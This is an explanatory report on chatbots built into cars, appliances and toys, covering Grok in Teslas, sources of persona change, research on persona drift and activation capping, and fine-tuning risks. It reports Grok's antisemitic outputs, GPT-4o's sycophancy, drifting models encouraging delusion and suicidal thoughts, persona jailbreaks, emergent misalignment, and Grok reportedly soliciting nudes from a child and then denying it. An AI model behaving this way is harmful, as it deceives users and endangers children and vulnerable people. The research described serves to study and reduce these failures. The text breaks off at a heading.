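# General-purpose chatbots with unstable personas in cars, appliances and toys

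## What is being built into cars, appliances and toys, and how does it work?

A built-in assistant is a chatbot that people use through a physical product, such as a car, a refrigerator or a toy, instead of through a phone or a web page. It usually runs on a general-purpose large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. The model's developer has then trained it further to hold a conversation. The same model may answer homework questions on a website and tell bedtime stories from inside a stuffed bear. The model supplier is the company that trains and runs the model. The device maker is the company that sells the car or the bear and chooses the model, the instructions and the settings.

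Every chatbot has a persona, the character it presents to users through its tone, its attitudes and the kinds of things it may say. This persona can change. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, and within days Tesla was delivering cars with Grok on board. People who dislike a chatbot on a website can close the page, but a car or a toy stays in the household for years. Whether that makes an unstable persona more dangerous depends largely on how these products work, and it is hard to settle because researchers have almost never tested one inside a device.

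### From a spoken question to a spoken reply

Suppose a Tesla driver wants to ask where she can charge the car near a decent café. She holds down the voice button on the steering wheel or says "Hey Grok", an option since spring 2026. A microphone in the cabin picks up her question. Up to this point, Tesla controls all the important parts, including the button and the microphone.

The car then sends her words to xAI's computers, where the language model runs. Tesla tells owners on its support page, *Grok*, that xAI processes the conversations and that Grok needs either Wi-Fi or Tesla's paid data plan. The car provides the microphone, loudspeaker and connection.

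In the traditional design, speech recognition comes next. Software detects when the driver has stopped talking and turns the sound into text. Other software then places the system prompt, a set of standing instructions the driver never sees, before that text. xAI's *Grok Voice Agent API* (2025), the December announcement that opened the company's voice technology to outside developers, includes a sample for a car. Its instructions are a single sentence, "You're an in-car assistant for Tesla." The sample also names a voice and lists three tools: web search, X search and navigation search. This is a demonstration, and the prompt in real cars is probably much longer. But it shows that a device maker can shape the persona through the system prompt, because the developer who buys access writes it.

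The combined text goes to the model, which produces a reply a fragment at a time. The supplier controls this stage. It chose the training data, did the further training that shapes the model's usual tone and which requests it tends to refuse, and decides when to replace the model with a newer one.

The café question needs facts the model does not have, so the model uses a tool. It outputs a request in a fixed format, for instance for a navigation search. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the results as text, and the model writes an answer from them. A chatbot can operate only what someone has connected to it in this way. Without a tool for the seats, it may still falsely claim to have moved the seat. Digital Citizen's *What Is Grok in Tesla and How Does It Work* warns owners about this kind of confabulation, with seats and climate controls as the examples.

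Guardrails, the measures meant to stop unwanted output, can be added at several points. The supplier trains the model to decline some requests. Either company can also write prohibitions into the system prompt and run a filter, a separate program that checks text and can block it. Finally, a synthetic voice speaks the reply through the car's speakers. The voice is as much a part of the persona as the wording. xAI offers several named voices, and a developer can make them whisper, sigh or laugh.

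Newer systems merge several of these steps. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, calls the traditional design a chained pipeline and recommends it where each stage has to be visible or replaceable. A developer can store the transcript, run policy checks before the model responds, and generate speech only once an answer is approved. In a speech-to-speech design, one model takes in sound, works out a response and produces sound. According to LiveKit, a software company that works with xAI, Grok uses this design and reliably responds in under 700 milliseconds. It also picks up cues in how a person speaks that a transcript would lose.

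The drawback is that the system no longer writes a draft before it speaks, and that draft is the easiest place to put a filter. A device maker could still check a transcript of the reply, but finishing the check before any sound plays would lose some of the speed. OpenAI also offers a hybrid, GPT-Live, in which one model conducts the conversation and passes harder work to another model in the background. The developer may pick that background model from a different provider, so the voice in a car or kitchen appliance could depend on two suppliers.

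Tesla says that conversations with Grok remain anonymous to Tesla and are not linked to the owner or the vehicle. Digital Citizen takes this to mean that Tesla cannot see them at all. If so, this is good for privacy, but Tesla has to rely on xAI or on complaints from owners to learn that the persona has gone wrong.

### What older voice control did differently

In *ChatGPT on the Road*, a driving-simulator study from Virginia Tech, Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025) trace spoken commands in cars to 1996, when Mercedes-Benz introduced Linguatronic, a hands-free voice control for car phones. They write that most in-car systems still use that era's "command and control" scheme, in which engineers tie particular phrases to particular functions and drivers have to remember the phrases. The *Voice Commands* page of Tesla's owner's manual, for example, lists templates such as "Call" followed by a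 contact's name, "Skip to next", or "Open" followed by the name of an app.

Such a system can mishear and play the wrong song or do nothing, but it can't express an unexpected opinion, because people at the company chose its possible responses in advance. A chatbot composes a new reply each time, and nobody at either company has read that reply before the driver hears it. The same flexibility lets a driver say that the cabin feels stuffy, without having to remember a set phrase, and lets the conversation turn to any subject.

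Responsibility was also simpler before Grok, which involves a second company. According to Tesla's *Voice Commands*, Tesla itself captures and processes transcriptions of the older commands, then promptly deletes them.

### Grok in Tesla cars, July 2025 to October 2026

Tesla is the best-documented case of a general-purpose chatbot in a mass-market product. Every new Tesla delivered in the United States from 12 July 2025 came with Grok. Older cars could also run it if they had recent software and an AMD processor, which Tesla began fitting around 2021. *Elon Musk's latest blending of business interests* (Mathews, 2025) described the supplier, xAI, as a privately held company that Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had launched two years before. It has since become part of SpaceX, another of his companies. Engadget's *Great, Grok is in cars now too* noted that Grok's arrival in Teslas came only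 a day after xAI published its apology for the antisemitic posts.

At that stage Grok could only talk. eWeek's *Tesla Rolls Out Grok AI Chatbot in Cars* (2025) quotes Tesla's release notes as saying that Grok "does not issue commands to your car" and that the existing voice commands remained unchanged. InsideEVs' *Tesla's Grok AI Has Landed. Here's What We Know* found this unusual, since other in-car assistants do operate the vehicle or its navigation. A persona failure in the summer of 2025 could therefore offend, mislead or distract the people in the car, but it could not operate the car's controls.

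Tesla lets owners choose Grok's persona and advertises a range of personalities from "Storyteller to Unhinged". Auto Express found that the options in British cars include an assistant, a language tutor, a therapist, a doctor, a conspiracy theorist and two modes for children, Kids Story Time and Kids Trivia Game. Other modes are rated 18+, among them "Unhinged", "Argumentative", "Romantic" and "Sexy". Verbal abuse is expected in "Unhinged" mode but would be a serious failure in Kids Story Time. A test of whether Grok has kept to its persona therefore has to start with which persona the user selected, and a family car may have several users.

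Grok later gained the ability to issue some commands. By December 2025, xAI said Grok had tools to read the vehicle's status, look up directions and control navigation in millions of vehicles. Tesla brought the assistant to Britain and the rest of Europe in February 2026. The Independent's *Tesla rolls out Grok AI assistant to UK and Europe* reports that it could handle navigation there and answer questions from the owner's manual. According to Digital Citizen, navigation works only with the "Assistant" personality, so at least in this case the choice of persona also changes what the chatbot can operate. In April 2026, Tesla still told owners on its support page that Grok issued no commands.

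Tesla then added hands-free activation, which S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla launches Spring Update 2026 software with ‘Hey Grok’ and more* lists among more than a dozen new features. The larger change came in July, when Grok became able to make phone calls, play music, adjust the climate and open the glovebox, according to Hart (2026) in *Tesla's free Summer update lets Grok control your car*.

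In September 2026 Tesla introduced Connectors, which link Grok to outside accounts such as Gmail and Google Calendar, and Grok Bot, which carries out errands in several steps. Bailey (2026), in *Grok in your Tesla just got connected to your inbox*, called it Grok's biggest jump in capability inside the cabin so far. *特斯拉北美车机上线Grok Bot，开车就能语音下单买咖啡、发邮件* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a driver who asks for her usual iced coffee while the car drives itself through a city. Grok finds a nearby Starbucks, sets the route, confirms the drink and the price, and places the order. Another bot can buy the contents of an Amazon basket with stored payment details. Any user can set up Connectors, but at launch Grok Bot was open only to SuperGrok Heavy subscribers, with other tiers to follow.

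Grok does not drive the car. Tech Times' *Grok V9 Rolls Into Tesla Cars and X* (2026) states that Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, is a separate system. But the coffee errand shows a link between them, because a chatbot that sets the destination influences where the driving software takes the car, even if it does not steer or brake.

By October 2026 Grok was also in Tesla's robotaxis. Tribuna's *Tesla convierte sus robotaxis en oficinas y tiendas portátiles* (2026) describes a module for carrying out tasks and talking with the passenger. Wilson (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab and Robotaxi*, counted more than 300 Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or driver, in Austin, Texas. He also noted that Tesla had not specified which tasks the bot performs in them or how it would handle unauthorised voice commands. The second omission seems more important, because strangers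 use these cars one after another all day.

### Narrower assistants, and what other makers use

Waymo, the robotaxi company that shares a parent with Google, was much more cautious when it put Google's Gemini model into its cars in July 2026. The chatbot is in beta and, according to Waymo (2026), stays inactive unless the rider chooses to use it.

More is known about Waymo's instructions than about Tesla's, because Jane Manchun Wong found a system prompt in the code of Waymo's app before the launch. The Decoder's *Waymo's leaked system prompt reveals a 1,200-line rulebook* reports that each rule describes a situation and the behaviour Waymo wants, then gives examples. If a rider asks for a cooler cabin, the assistant should change the temperature setting, and the prompt lists searching the web for ways to cool a car as an error. Waymo's engineers also distinguished the assistant from the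 driving system in the prompt.

Wong published the complete list of twelve functions the model can use. They cover the cabin lights, music playback, fan speed, temperature, the car's current location and a call to rider support. The model can't change the volume, windows, seats or route, and has to direct riders to the screen or the app for those. Android Authority reports that in the launched version, riders can also ask Gemini to pull the car over, although it has no control over movement or routing and no access to live driving data.

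Waymo limits its model with a long prompt and a list of functions. The model may fail to follow the prompt, but even if it slips out of its persona, it still has no function for opening a window. Grok in a Tesla has been gaining functions, and the accounts that come with them, every few months.

Most other car makers buy their AI models from other companies, often through an intermediary. According to Bond and colleagues, Volkswagen announced at the 2024 Consumer Electronics Show that it would bring ChatGPT to some of its cars through Cerence, which makes software for cars. The assistant therefore depends on Volkswagen, Cerence and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Volkswagen later offered a Gemini-based assistant in its phone app. BMW worked with Amazon's Alexa, and Mercedes-Benz tested ChatGPT as an addition to its own assistant. General Motors partnered with Microsoft's cloud service in 2023,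 then said in October 2025 that it would bring Gemini to its cars from 2026. These arrangements change so quickly that a car's brand is a poor guide to which AI model it uses.

AI assistants were already common and powerful in cars in China when Grok reached its first Teslas, according to InsideEVs. Most of the suppliers there are Chinese. Geely announced in early 2025 that it would use DeepSeek's models, and BMW did the same for the cars it sells in China. The same car can therefore have different models in different countries, with different training and habits of refusal.

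Companies are also building large language models into home devices. In February 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of its assistant rebuilt around large language models, including Anthropic's as well as its own. Later that year, Google said Gemini would replace Google Assistant on its home speakers, including ones it had sold years before. Ahead of the January 2026 electronics show, Samsung announced that its Family Hub refrigerators would use Gemini, mainly to recognise food. Keeping track of groceries is a narrow task, but the assistant that does it runs on a general-purpose model.

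Mattel, the maker of Barbie and one of the largest toy companies, announced a partnership with OpenAI in June 2025. FoloToy, a much smaller company, sold a teddy bear called Kumma that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model built for general use and not for small children. A toy maker can enter this market without training a model. It can rent one by the minute, write a system prompt about a friendly bear, and put a microphone and speaker inside the plush.

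### Long-lived products, short-lived models

The average car on American roads is more than twelve years old, and a refrigerator commonly lasts ten years or longer. Language models are replaced much sooner. Musk announced on 5 June 2026 that xAI had finished training Grok V9-Medium, and five days later Tech Times reported that the company had begun moving it into Teslas. The model had 1.5 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, about three times its predecessor's roughly 500 billion. If the model were replaced once a year, a car that lasts twelve years would run a dozen models, and its first owner would have tried only one of them before buying.

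Tech Times describes these upgrades as over-the-air updates, meaning new software that the car receives through its data connection. Changing the model may not require such an update. xAI processes the conversations on its own computers, so it can change which model the button opens without installing anything on the car (a server-side change).

A device maker's control over model changes depends on whether its software requests a fixed version or an alias that always points to the newest model. LiteLLM's *xAI Voice Agent (Realtime API)*, a third-party guide to connecting software to Grok's voice models, lists such an alias. It also lists one model as recommended and an older one as deprecated, less than a year after xAI first opened the service to developers. A device maker that uses the alias gets each new model automatically, even if it has not tested that model in its product, while a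 fixed version remains available only until the supplier withdraws it.

Makers also have a financial reason to change these services. xAI launched its voice service at five cents per minute of audio. At that rate, a child who talks to a toy for half an hour a day would cost the toy maker $1.50 a day, or about $550 a year, far more than most toys sell for. Large customers may well pay less, and cheaper models exist. Still, a maker that is paid once for a toy and then pays for every minute of talk has an ongoing reason to charge a subscription, switch to a cheaper model or shut the service down. Tesla tells owners that Grok's availability may change or end at any time.

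## Why does a chatbot's persona change?

A chatbot's persona can change because the user picks another one, because a company alters the model or its system prompt, or because the persona drifts from the intended character during a conversation, even though no settings have changed. A passenger may notice that a pleasant voice has become unpleasant without being able to tell which of these happened, and a remedy for one cause does little for the others.

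A persona menu like Tesla's most likely works by swapping one system prompt for another, perhaps with a different voice. Locking the adult personas, or having the car return to a mild default each time it starts, would help a child who gets in after a parent has chosen "Unhinged", but more testing of the model would not. A company that changes the model or the prompt can test the change before release and undo it afterwards. Drift is harder to deal with because it occurs in a model that has passed its tests and has not changed since, so a person or software has to catch it during the conversation.

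### Grok's instructions, May and July 2025

Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 came from a change made by its developer, xAI. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code upstream of @grok, the chatbot's account for answering people on X. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update added instructions that xAI had already retired. The next day Grok praised Hitler, sometimes unprompted, and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape narratives. xAI noticed the problem that morning and switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update.

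The Dutch site *groks instructies* has a fuller copy of the statement that includes all eleven added instructions. Many are routine, such as telling Grok not to include links, to reply in the language of the post and to admit when it is guessing. xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to find out which ones matter, and blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. xAI concluded that these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and reinforce whatever earlier posts in the thread had expressed, including hate speech.

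None of the eleven lines mentions Jews or Hitler. A toy maker could easily tell a talking bear to be engaging and match the child's tone, and see nothing wrong with those instructions.

xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" and that no other service running on its models was affected. If so, a product with its own system prompt would have behaved normally on 8 July, even if it ran on the same model. A change to the model itself, however, can affect every product that uses that model.

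This account comes from xAI, the company that made the mistake, and may be incomplete. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) notes that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend. The new text told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and was not one of the three lines xAI blamed. Czopek thinks Grok's training and the material it collects probably contributed too. Both explanations can be true, because instructions can only set off behaviour that the model has learned to produce.

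xAI deleted the old instructions, simulated the threads that had set off the posts, and added monitoring. On 9 July Musk presented a new model, Grok 4, as CBS News' *Musk unveils Grok 4 update* reports. So by 12 July, when new Teslas began to arrive with Grok, xAI had both a corrected prompt and a new model. Grok 4 soon needed a correction of its own. When users asked what it thought about a subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's opinion first. xAI changed the system prompt again, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

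xAI had promised tighter control of prompts only weeks earlier. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, someone changed the X bot's prompt so that it would give a particular response on a political topic. For a few hours, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes, Grok kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast had asked about a player's statistics. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that someone who asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service got the same treatment. xAI said that the change was unauthorised and that whoever made it had got round the company's review of prompt changes. It promised further checks, public system prompts and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It had blamed a rogue edit in February as well,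 when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation.

The May failure happened after a person edited the prompt, and the July one, less than eight weeks later, happened after a code update added text to it. xAI says it already tested each new model, and then the model with its prompt and tools, before connecting it to X. Those tests missed the July change, probably because they didn't cover the code that added the old lines. A device maker that approves its own prompt has the same gap if its supplier's software can add to that prompt later.

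### GPT-4o's training, April 2025

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to the model itself, GPT-4o, made ChatGPT sycophantic, eager to please at the expense of honesty or good sense. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The trouble began with reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

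The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It launched the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. A flattering persona may do especially well in a short trial because the harm comes from months of agreement.

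OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday it changed the system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because it still had the old model and ran every copy itself. OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand because it expected users to notice little difference. The update was one of five major changes to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year.

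### How researchers measure a persona

A chatbot's persona can drift without a new prompt or a new model. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026) describes a way to measure, from inside the model, how far a chatbot has moved from its usual character.

As a language model processes each fragment of text, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Earlier research found that some directions in this space correspond to traits. For instance, a model becomes more flattering when its activations move in a particular direction. Lu and colleagues asked whether there is also a direction for being the Assistant, the helpful default character that developers train a model to play.

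The researchers studied three models whose internals are open to anyone: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Another model helped them list 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost. For each role, they combined five system prompts telling the model to play it with 240 questions, such as what the model thinks of people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 responses per role. A further model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then averaged the middle-layer activations from the successful responses to get the role's vector, which is its position in the space. They did the same for responses in which the model answered as itself.

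The characters turned out to differ in fairly few ways. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among them. In all three models the most important direction ran from fantastical figures, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default persona sat almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis by a subtraction:

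Assistant Axis = average activation of the default persona − average of the fully played roles

The researchers project a reply's activations onto the axis, which means they calculate how far the activations extend in that direction. A high value means the model is close to its default character, and a low value means it is closer to a different one.

An axis like this could be just a by-product of the persona, so the researchers tested whether moving the model's activations along it would change the persona. They told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked for its name. Normally it replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When they moved its activations away from the Assistant end, it said it was "Alex Carter", a software developer with more than ten years of experience. When they moved them further, it played a coder who prayed to "the god of the code". The axis therefore influences which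 character the model plays.

Nearly the same main directions exist in the version of Gemma that Google had not yet trained as a chatbot. This suggests that a model learns its range of characters from the text it is first trained on, and that later training moves it to one region among them. The researchers write that this later training "only loosely tethers" the model to that region.

### Which conversations cause drift

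Lu and colleagues next had three other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations in each of four areas, with no system prompt for the model under study. All three models under study stayed near the Assistant end when helping with coding and writing. They moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical conversations about the nature of AI. This happened regardless of which model played the user.

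The persona tended to drift when users pressed the chatbot to reflect on itself, asked what its experience felt like, demanded a particular literary voice or disclosed emotional distress. It stayed in place when they requested a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit. The content of the latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply moved from the previous one. So the persona depends heavily on what the user has just said, not simply on how long the conversation has lasted. Long emotional conversations cause drift because the user keeps sending messages that pull the persona away.

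A chatbot that has drifted from its usual persona can also return to it. In one example, Qwen took on the role of a broker of inside information and gave unethical advice. The user then asked several ordinary questions about investing, and the model moved back towards the Assistant persona. Qwen refused the next harmful request, about a fake passport, in half of the runs.

A persona far from the default is not always harmful. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model one of the 275 roles, asked an innocent question, and then asked a harmful one, for example about ransomware. Models that had started farther from the Assistant end gave harmful answers more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles are about equally far from that end, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. Personas that users select from a menu, such as a storyteller or an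 insulting companion, also move the model away from its default, so the maker has to test each one separately.

In some of the simulated conversations, the model gave harmful replies to users who had not tried to trick it. When a user who believed he was uncovering a conscious AI mentioned that his family was worried about him, Qwen assured him, "You're not losing touch with reality." Llama ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts in a conversation with an increasingly distressed user.

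### Activation capping

Activation capping, the remedy that Lu and colleagues propose, keeps the model from moving too far along the axis. It is a floor, and the model calculates it while producing each fragment of a reply:

new h = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto the axis, and τ is the floor. Suppose the floor is 10. If the projection is 13, it exceeds the floor by 3, the smaller of 3 and 0 is 0, and h doesn't change. If the projection is 6, the difference is −4, so the formula adds 4v to h, which raises the projection to 10. The rest of the activation stays the same, so the model can still talk about the same subject.

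The researchers set the floor at the value that a quarter of 912,000 earlier responses fell below, which is roughly the average for default replies. Capping one layer was not enough, so they capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and sixteen of Llama's 80.

They then tried 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to help with something harmful by assigning it a character who would. Capping reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. The researchers also tested instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They found no overall loss of ability, and a few scores rose slightly.

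That is a good result for so simple a method, but it leaves many harmful replies. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, and a 60% cut from a rate of 80% leaves 32%. The figure also comes from deliberate attacks. The evidence on drift in ordinary conversation is a few case studies in which the researchers replayed the user's messages with the cap on. Qwen then responded to the supposed discovery of a conscious AI with suitable caution, and Llama responded to the user's distress by suggesting contact with other people.

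### Later models and other languages

The three models were not among the most capable even when the study appeared, and none used step-by-step reasoning. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in a wider range of models, using a method that needs no access to the models' internals. They collected 57 long programming sessions from real users, copied each one at several points, and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language the model likes best. A model in its default persona tends to reply that it has no preferences. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length.

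After a real session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower on a 0-to-3 scale than they did after filler. The drop was already there at the first measurement and did not build up steadily. In September 2026 Ding and colleagues added newer models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 drifted most, by 1.20 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 hardly drifted at all, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between. A device maker therefore can't assume that the next version of a model will be steadier than the last.

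The size of these effects is uncertain because another AI model scores them. When the researchers compared scores from five such AI judges across the whole collection, the scores differed even on whether the average drift was positive or negative, although they agreed on which models drifted more. Stating a favourite programming language is also very different from encouraging a delusion. Lu and colleagues had found that the persona stayed largely stable during coding. The two studies may be measuring different things, since steering a model along the one axis that Ding and colleagues tested did not reproduce the drift they had scored.

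Their remedy is more practical for most companies because anyone who can send messages to a model can use it. They inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens, or word fragments, that reminded the model it was an AI assistant and gave an example of the expected format. This brought nearly all the models back to their usual manner. However, it seems to work as a general reset, since a reminder that didn't mention the persona was just as good at restoring the required answer format.

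A second study of Qwen, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026), recovered almost the same Assistant Axis in English from only 30 roles and 50 questions. Repeating the procedure in 30 other languages gave noticeably different directions. On a measure where 1 means the same direction as in English, Spanish scored 0.911 and Swahili 0.378. In all 30 languages, the model's ordinary replies lay below the floor that suits English, so a cap set for English would constantly interfere with normal conversation. The study relied on machine translations that no person had checked. Still, a maker that sells the same toy bear in Madrid and Nairobi should not expect English tests to cover both.

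### Fine-tuning by the device maker

A device maker may also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A toy company might use a few thousand bedtime stories told in the voice of its bear, and this training can change the chatbot's behavior well beyond storytelling.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on the narrow task of writing insecure computer code, and the models began to behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) explains that the model's behaviour gets worse across many subjects the new training never touched, whereas a model that has only lost its caution stops refusing harmful requests.

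One explanation is that the training strengthens a character the model already contains. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, describes a way to look for this, which Lu and colleagues built on. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a single trait, such as flattery or making things up. To find it, researchers instruct the model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and take the difference between the average activations. According to the summary in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that the further fine-tuning shifts a model along such a vector, the more strongly the model shows the trait. Even training on mathematics problems with wrong solutions increased the model's tendency towards "evil". They proposed checking training data against the vectors beforehand to flag datasets that would push the model towards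 unwanted traits.

Studies disagree about how often this happens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, and its cause as unsettled. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. In most cases the models learned their task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem while keeping over 90% of task performance. For closed models, whose intermediate stages customers can't inspect, a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step) removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

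Some other fixes may only hide the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises results from Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who examined three methods that reduce bad behaviour in general tests. Some bad behaviour remained and appeared in response to particular triggers, including prompts that resembled the original training examples. Children will give a fine-tuned toy the prompts most like its training examples every day, and a maker that tests only with a standard list of questions could miss those prompts.

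Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less safe, as experiments on models that accept speech have shown. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three such models on harmless spoken questions and answers, then gave them harmful requests in a synthetic voice. Before the training, the models complied with between 0.2% and 8% of the requests in one set. After training on randomly chosen samples, the rate usually rose, in one case to 33%. The highest rate, 87%, came after the researchers deliberately chose the harmless recordings whose content was closest to harmful requests. A written system prompt about safety brought compliance back to nearly zero. These experiments measured refusals, not character, but a manufacturer would use the same kind of training to give a toy bear a warmer manner of speaking.

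### What carries over to cars and toys

A talking toy can easily combine several of the conditions that caused drift in these experiments. A child may talk to it for an hour, ask it to be a dragon, and tell it about a bad day at school. Conversations in cars vary more. A request for a charging station is the kind of bounded task that kept the models near their default persona, and it might bring a drifting chatbot back to it. A lonely driver's two-hour conversation about a divorce is closer to the ones in which the models drifted.

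A toy's persona can also drift toward the default Assistant, which Lu and colleagues did not study. They measured movement away from that default, while a toy maker sets its bear's character in the system prompt. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2024 that models drifted significantly from such instructions within eight rounds of conversation. This is probably because the system prompt has less influence as the conversation grows. The paper also cites work that found models eventually fall back on their default way of responding. So the bear might become something strange, or it might become a general-purpose assistant that answers a five-year-old as it would an adult, which is less alarming but still a product failure.

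The main experiments on drift used text. The users in Lu and colleagues' conversations were other AI models, and none played a child or someone driving. Speech might make drift worse, because a speech-to-speech model also picks up the emotion in a voice, or it might make little difference. Roh and colleagues found that the models' refusals of spoken requests were fragile because they came from training on text, so a persona that is stable in writing may not be equally stable in speech.

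Many device makers cannot use activation capping, the most thoroughly tested remedy, because it changes numbers inside the model as it runs. A company that rents a closed model from OpenAI or xAI can only send in text or sound and receive a reply, so the supplier would have to apply the cap. A maker could instead run an open model on its own computers and set a floor for each language it sells in. It would then have to check that the cap did not also weaken the bear's character. In Lu and colleagues' insider-trading example, the capped model still played the broker but refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives, which is encouraging, though it is a single conversation. With a closed model, a maker can insert reminders like the one Ding and colleagues used, or start a new conversation after a set time, though the toy will then forget what the child has just told it.

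## What has gone wrong in products already on sale?

A widely reported chatbot failure happened in a Tesla in Toronto in October 2025, and nearly everything known about it comes from one parent. The evidence on toys is stronger because consumer groups have bought them, talked to them at length and published the answers.

### A family car in Toronto

Canadian journalist Farah Nasser told CBC News that Grok asked her 12-year-old son, "Why don't you send me some nudes?" while she was driving him, her daughter and her daughter's friend home from school. The children had been asking Grok whether Cristiano Ronaldo or Lionel Messi was the better footballer. MobileSyrup's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI reportedly asked Toronto boy to send nudes* (2025) summarises CBC's report, and Ground News' *Toronto Mother Alleges Tesla's Grok Asked Her 12-Year-Old for Nude Photos* gives the date as 17 October.

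The family had owned their Model 3 since 2022, the year before Musk launched xAI, so they could not have considered Grok when they chose the car. The chatbot arrived in an over-the-air update. It seemed harmless at first, according to Accardi in *Tesla’s Dashboard Grok AI Makes An Inappropriate Request To Kids*, and the boy had used it to ask how much sugar was in his sister's dessert.

He had chosen "Gork", a lazy male character among Grok's personas. Nasser told CBC that both the "not safe for work" setting and children's mode were off.

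Nasser was driving and did not record the remark. When she reached her garage, she sent the children indoors and filmed herself asking Grok about it. According to Ground News' summary, she filmed parts of the original exchange, but in her own caption, quoted by the Canadian site Daily Hive, she wrote that she wished she had taped it. CBC could not verify the original conversation.

In the video, which Daily Hive describes in detail, Grok calls Nasser a "weirdo" when she brings up the football question. She then says it had earlier asked for something to be sent, and asks what. "A nude, probably," it replies. Asked why, it makes a crude sexual joke. When Nasser says it had been talking to a 10-year-old (she told CBC it was her 12-year-old son), Grok denies everything, then suggests it had meant to ask for a newt.

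The video is weak evidence of what Grok said on the road. A language model asked to explain an earlier remark tends to produce something plausible whether or not it can consult the earlier conversation, and Nasser's question had already suggested part of the answer. The video does show Grok making sexual jokes to a user who had not asked for any, with the adult setting off as far as Nasser knew, and continuing to joke after she mentioned a child. The remark she reports would be consistent with that behavior.

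It is also unclear whether this was persona drift. Gork was rude from its first reply in the garage, so the talk about football may have turned sexual because the persona's instructions allowed it. If so, the faults were the persona's design and how freely it was offered in a family car, and a test of whether Grok stayed in character would have missed them. Only the system prompt and a transcript of the first conversation could settle this.

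xAI processes Grok's conversations and was probably the company best placed to check. It sent both CBC and Daily Hive the same reply, apparently an automatic one: "Legacy media lies." Tesla did not answer CBC at all. Grok's policy states that the service is not directed at children under 13 and that older teenagers need a parent's permission. Such a rule is hard to apply in a car, where the account belongs to an adult and anyone in the back seat can speak.

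The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also lists the incident in its database of AI incidents. The entry's headline, *Tesla Grok AI Chatbot Solicits Nudes from 12-Year-Old in Toronto* (2025), presents the request as fact, and an AI system wrote the summary below it. The entry adds no evidence to Nasser's account, and anyone who counts incidents by counting reports would count hers several times.

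### Grok's modes for children

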